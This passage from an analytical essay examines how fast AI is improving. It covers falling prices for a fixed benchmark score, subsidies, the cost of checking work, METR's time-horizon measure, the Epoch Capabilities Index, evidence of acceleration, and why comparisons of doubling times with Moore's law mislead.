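Developers can train a model on questions that resemble a benchmark's. A small, cheap model might then match o3's score on GPQA Diamond without matching o3 at anything else, and the measured price would fall more than the price of general ability. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge this risk. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* argues that such training can't explain the whole price drop.

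The results for games give some support to that argument. Developers have less commercial reason to train a model for game puzzles than for mathematics, so the 7- to 10-fold fall in price on those two benchmarks may be less inflated. That is still faster than the price of sequencing fell in its best three years. However, prices could also have fallen more slowly for games for unrelated reasons, such as the games needing skills that language models acquire less easily.

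High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026, according to its *Publications*, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks its staff do, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the top two models on Epoch AI's own capability index.

### Subsidies and profits

A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies can make large losses because investors support them. Prices might have fallen partly because the companies charge less than it costs to run the models. The commenter expected that adding the losses back to prices would show a much slower decline.

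Subsidies can explain part of the fall, but probably not most of it. A subsidy speeds up the decline only if it grows as a share of costs. Suppose companies covered their costs in the first year and three years later charged only 10% of them. At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen about 2,200-fold. The subsidy would account for a factor of 10, leaving a 220-fold fall in the companies' costs, which is still sixfold a year. Companies could not repeat the effect, since another tenfold cut would mean charging only 1% of costs.

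When competition removes a large profit on a model, the price falls even if the cost of running the model does not. Emberson and Roodman note that unusually high profits on any particular model may not last, and that this is both a cause and a result of the race between developers.

### What buyers actually pay

The 13-fold figure applies to a customer who switches to the cheapest suitable model whenever a new one appears. The researchers acknowledge that real users don't do this and so save less.

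Companies can keep paying about the same per token even as the price of a given level of intelligence falls sharply. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis studied sales through OpenRouter, a service that gives companies access to many models. They found that the price of a given level of intelligence had fallen about a thousandfold, but companies mostly used the savings to buy better models. According to passages quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the average price paid per token stayed fairly stable, while the median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. The economists compare this to personal computers and smartphones, whose prices fell modestly while the machines became far more capable.

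### The cost of checking work

Another reader of the article argued that the price of an answer is only part of the price of finished work, because a company also pays for failed attempts, software that checks the results, and a person who approves them. The reader expected the cost of completed and checked work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues proposed a measure that includes the failed attempts, in *Cost-of-Pass* (2025):

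cost of a correct answer = cost of one attempt / probability that it is correct

If an attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds 40% of the time, a correct answer costs 5 cents on average. This assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer for free. Adding a cost for each check gives:

cost of a checked answer = (cost of one attempt + cost of one check) / probability that it is correct

Suppose that a model is right 80% of the time and that checking each attempt takes $2 worth of a person's time (both figures are invented). If an attempt costs 30 cents, each correct, checked answer costs about $2.88. If the price of an attempt falls to $0.0004, that answer costs about $2.50. Making the model about 750 times cheaper therefore reduces the cost of the work by only 13%, and further price cuts would save almost nothing.

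The objection is strongest where only a person can judge the result, as with legal advice, and much weaker where a computer can check it, for example by running a program's tests. More reliable models would also help, because they would succeed more often and need less checking. NHGRI's cost per genome also leaves out quality control and most of the later analysis, so such omissions do not favour AI in a comparison with sequencing.

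### How much of the fall is technical progress

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, made a separate estimate of the fall in AI prices and tried to divide it between its causes. They collected the prices of many models between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived web pages, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark. They then fitted a formula:

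ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × time

Price here is the cost of running the whole benchmark. The second term accounts for better models costing more, so β₂ measures how fast the price falls at a given score. The researchers kept a model only if, at its release, no earlier model was both cheaper and higher-scoring.

By this method, prices fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on the mock AIME. They fell 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, but that figure is based on 13 observations. Its 90% confidence interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall. Gundlach and colleagues summarise their results as a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

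To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can offer the same open model, so none can charge much more than the model costs to run. The researchers then removed the effect of cheaper chips by assuming that the cost of a fixed amount of computing fell 30% a year, or by a factor of about 1.43.

| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
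|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, after removing cheaper chips | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The researchers attribute the remaining factor of about 3 to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better training data and distillation. Using Epoch AI's newer rate of 1.49 for chips would lower this factor only to about 3.1. The confidence intervals are a bigger concern, since they run from about 1.5 to 7 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 8 on the AIME.

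The rate also depends on which models are included. When the researchers included all open-weight models instead of only the best value, the price on GPQA Diamond fell 1.2-fold a year, a smaller drop than cheaper chips alone would produce. They suggest that many developers were aiming for something other than a low price on these tests, such as speed. That is plausible, but the factor of 3 still describes the best-value models, not the average one.

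Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate is higher than most of these figures, though it lies inside the interval for the AIME. The two studies cover different periods, and the price of reaching a given score falls at very different rates depending on the score. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. A study with more new, high scores will therefore find a faster average. The studies do not independently confirm each other, because Gundlach and colleagues took their scores and token counts from Epoch AI. But they analysed the data differently, and even the lower results are well above the long-run rates for computing and sequencing.

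### Cheaper capability and better capability

All these estimates measure the cost of reaching a fixed score. People who ask how quickly AI is advancing usually want to know how fast the best score is rising. METR treats the two as separate measures, and one can't be calculated from the other without more information.

Suppose that a model's score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in spending, and that every score becomes 13 times cheaper each year. For a customer with a fixed budget:

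yearly gain in score = b × log₁₀ 13 ≈ 1.1 × b

The score rises by about 3 points a year if b is 3 and by about 17 if b is 15. The same fall in price can therefore accompany slow or fast progress, depending on how much extra spending improves the score.

Even this calculation assumes that new models make all scores cheaper by the same factor. METR sees some reason to doubt this, because new models often reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price. It cites McFadyen and colleagues, who found that the gains between generations came mainly from models completing more tasks, and more reliably, and less from efficiency. A price series can't show such a gain, because a score that no earlier model could reach has no earlier price for comparison.

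In this respect a falling price can understate progress, but it can also overstate it, because developers and their customers have been paying more and more for the best results. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They cite an extreme case from 2024, when OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on a set of visual puzzles. Training has also become more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year.

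The price of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of computing falls tenfold, but improving the score by 1% takes a hundred times as much computing. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one did, although matching the old score has become much cheaper.

Analysts disagree about how long a new capability stays expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that models which reason at length impose a lasting cost, because the developer pays for the reasoning every time someone uses the model but pays for training only once. Epoch AI replied that this cost might not last, since the price of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. The reply is convincing for a customer who is happy with last year's best model, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to set the next record,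 because the level to beat keeps rising.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen if the cost of running the test had stayed constant. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the rate of improvement fell by about half. By their figures, if a model answered half the questions correctly, its successor a year later would answer about 79% correctly, or about 66% at the same cost. Record-setting models improved 48% faster than the cost-adjusted trend on GPQA Diamond, but only 14% faster on the AIME and 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers suggest that training by trial and error, which raises scores without directly making the finished model more expensive to run, may have helped more with mathematics and programming. If budgets for running models stopped growing, progress might therefore slow sharply on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

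## Direct measurements of AI capability

To measure how fast the best models are improving, researchers have to test successive generations on the same tasks. The best-known attempt is METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can complete. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* uses Moore's law to introduce the chart and reports that nothing else in the AI boom has caught the public's attention in the same way.

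### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, so the time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another took people 56 minutes, and making a financial testing tool run 30 times faster took eight hours.

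The researchers first timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that suits quantities that differ by large factors. For 21 tasks without a successful time, they used their own estimates.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, the same S shape as in the spread of broadband, except that it falls as tasks get longer:

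probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the probability of success is 50%.

The last step was to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, and doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Comparing only GPT-2 and o3 gives a doubling time of about 190 days, so in this case the endpoints alone give a similar estimate. But the models in between are needed to see that o3 was above the trend, an early sign that progress might be speeding up.

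### The latest estimates

METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with more tasks. The doubling time for the whole period was 196 days with either set of tasks. For models released since 2023, however, it was 165 days with the original set and 131 with the larger one. The estimate of the recent pace therefore depends considerably on which tasks METR includes.

Estimates of individual models' time horizons have become very uncertain. At the start of 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out in February. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of around 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons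 of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

The intervals widened because METR was running out of hard tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. If the model completes nearly all of them, many horizons fit its results about equally well, and small choices in the analysis start to matter. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

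Longer tasks take a lot of work to make. According to a reply to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, collecting even the incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years. Timing three people on a single 100-hour task would take 300 hours of skilled work, and some of them might fail the task.

METR published an update in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. When models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse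 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whose time, and how much success

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR took its human completion times from a very small and biased sample. Most of the people had attended a top-100 university worldwide. METR measures a model's time horizon by how long tasks take humans, and slower people would have taken longer, so this bias probably makes the horizons shorter.

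The sample affects METR's time horizons much more than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It remains an open problem that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong too.

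A larger difficulty is that the people who were timed had never seen the projects before. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own software. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. A horizon of 16 hours might be only one to three hours of work for someone who knows the project.

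Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. On METR's first set of tasks, the horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter, though they doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. Even at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

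Marcus is right that users need reliability, and measuring at a higher success rate could also partly ease the shortage of hard tasks. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was about four hours, well within the range METR can measure, so METR can track the 80% horizon for longer before it runs out of hard enough tasks.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. They rarely involve other people, limited resources or mistakes that are hard to undo. Witkin considers them too unrealistic to show whether AI will replace workers. Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether conditions change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. Much ordinary work is messier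 than any of these tasks, so the result only partly answers Witkin. The tasks also mostly involve software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons were very different.

Evidence from real work has also been available since September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents completed tasks from the company's own research. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks than the March agents did on tasks half as long. At that fairly low success rate, the length of task the agents could handle more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Some of the gain may come from staff learning which tasks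 to give the agents.

Naam draws a less favourable conclusion from the same data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that AI reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates that extend METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates imply. Both readings could be correct if agents became much better at long tasks but only slightly more reliable on short ones.

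The gap of 33 to 41 times is larger than the 5-to-18-times gap METR found between contractors and maintainers, so unfamiliarity with the projects probably explains much of it, but not all. Naam's figures are strong evidence against treating METR's horizon as the length of job a company can safely hand to an AI. They are weaker evidence about the trend, because they cover only a few months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

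The time horizon depends on one collection of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Averaging the scores would not work, because few models have taken every test and the old tests are now too easy. The index instead uses a method from the design of school exams, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index limited to mathematics:

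probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose one model took only an easy test, another took only a hard test, and a third took both. The third model's scores show how much harder the hard test is, which makes it possible to compare the other two models.

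The formula is nearly the same as METR's, but METR measures difficulty in human time, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores. Epoch AI therefore doesn't need to time people, but its scale has no natural unit. Adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Epoch AI had to choose the scale for its mathematics index, and it set Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, GPT-5 scores 15% higher. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50, GPT-5 would score 67% higher with the same answers. Celsius temperatures have the same property, since 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

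### Has progress sped up?

The size of a point on the index is arbitrary, but rates of increase in two periods can be compared because rescaling the index changes both by the same factor. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration of 40%, which Epoch AI dates to October 2024. Both accelerations came around the time developers introduced reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The ECI data from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the rate before April 2024 is also very uncertain.

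Epoch AI tested whether the speed-up was real by fitting several kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later models' results. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. The best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

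The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and trial and error works well. AI progress may therefore have accelerated much less in other kinds of work, though WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

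AI progress may have accelerated a second time since late 2025. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published a report in November 2026. Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

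Other companies' data show a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, and the two versions may not be comparable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts that the released models alone could show a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. The case for a faster trend depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

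Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can also spend more on experiments and staff. The evidence for the 2024 acceleration is stronger because that acceleration appears in several measures and across many developers.

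### What doubles when a time horizon doubles

In Kwa and colleagues' data, a model's horizon at 80% success was typically one-fifth as long as its horizon at 50%. For a model with that ratio, METR's formula gives a β of about 0.86. The table shows what happens when the 50% horizon doubles from one hour to two and β stays the same.

| Length of task | Success with a one-hour horizon | Success with a two-hour horizon |
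|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 82% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 64% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 23% |

Neither the success rate nor the failure rate changes by a factor of two on any of these tasks. A customer with many ten-minute tasks would notice somewhat fewer failures, while one with eight-hour tasks would still see the model fail three times out of four.

One doubling of the time horizon can also be much harder to achieve than another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of the exponential trend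 may reflect how difficulty happened to vary across METR's tasks.

The same progress can appear linear on the ECI and exponential when measured by the 80% horizon. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double three times a year, an eightfold gain. Neither scale gives the true amount of capability, so "twice as capable" has a definite meaning only when the writer says what doubled.

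### Doubling times beside Moore's law

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) charts the doubling times of several AI measures next to Moore's law and concludes that many of these measures are growing faster. One is the length of task that AI can complete, which doubles about every seven months. According to the paper, AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year" and could be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030.

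The arithmetic is correct, since doubling every seven months multiplies a quantity by 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year. But the quantity that doubles is the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success. If that length started at one minute, a 5,000-fold increase would bring it to 83 hours, about two weeks of work. Researchers could test that remarkable forecast, but they could not test whether a model is 5,000 times as capable. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks.

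Dividing one doubling time by another doesn't show how much faster one technology is advancing than the other. A doubling time only compares a quantity with its own past, and it changes when someone measures the same progress in another way. For example, if the number of transistors that fit on a given area of chip doubles every two years, the width of each transistor halves only every four. So although Moore's law has a doubling time of 24 months and the AI measure has one of 7 months, it doesn't follow that AI is advancing 3.4 times as fast as chips.

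The measured rate of AI progress also depends on the choice of scale. The square root of task length doubles every 14 months, task length itself every seven, and its square every three and a half. AI would be improving 1.7, 3.4 or 6.9 times as fast as chips, depending on which measure a writer picks. Nobody has shown that any of the three is proportional to capability. The ratio of 6.2 between the rates at which AI and computing prices are falling is easier to interpret, because both rates describe the dollar cost of a fixed result.

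O'Neill and colleagues' comparison works better for training compute, which they say doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. Chips perform this computation, so it makes sense to ask, as Korinek did, how much of the growth came from better chips and how much from larger budgets.

Linking chips to capability requires an experiment or a long record of both, such as the one Thompson and colleagues collected for chess. Chess ratings rose by a fairly steady number of points a year, so they had no constant doubling time, but they followed computing power closely enough to be useful for forecasting.

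### What past trends can add

Direct measurements are better evidence of AI's current pace than any comparison with phones or broadband, but they leave its future pace very uncertain. If time horizons keep doubling every 196 days, as they have on average since 2019, they will grow about 630-fold in five years. If they keep doubling every 131 days, the rate since 2023, they will grow about 16,000-fold. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 25, and seven years of data on AI aren't enough to determine which rate to use.

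Older technologies give some idea of how long exponential trends last. Computing has kept getting cheaper for about eighty years, but in Nordhaus's record the fastest decade of progress was more than three times as fast as the slowest, measured in log points. If the growth rate of AI time horizons varied as much, a doubling time of four months could lengthen to more than a year without the exponential trend ending. The steepest fall in the cost of DNA sequencing lasted about four years. These records justify more confidence that AI will keep improving than that it will keep its most recent pace, although most of them come from technologies that succeeded.

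Past forecasts also show how quickly uncertainty grows. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast variance, a five-year forecast based on seven years of data should have a range about 2.7 times as wide, on a logarithmic scale, as a one-year forecast based on the same data.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She allowed for a possible speed-up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. After the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 in February, she called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

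If Cotra's uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her 95% range would have run from about 8 to 75 hours, roughly a tenfold spread. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 had a twelvefold spread, so METR was less certain about a model it had already tested than Cotra was about one ten months away. A forecaster who estimated typical errors from price records would still be too confident about AI, because a chip's price is much easier to measure than a model's ability.
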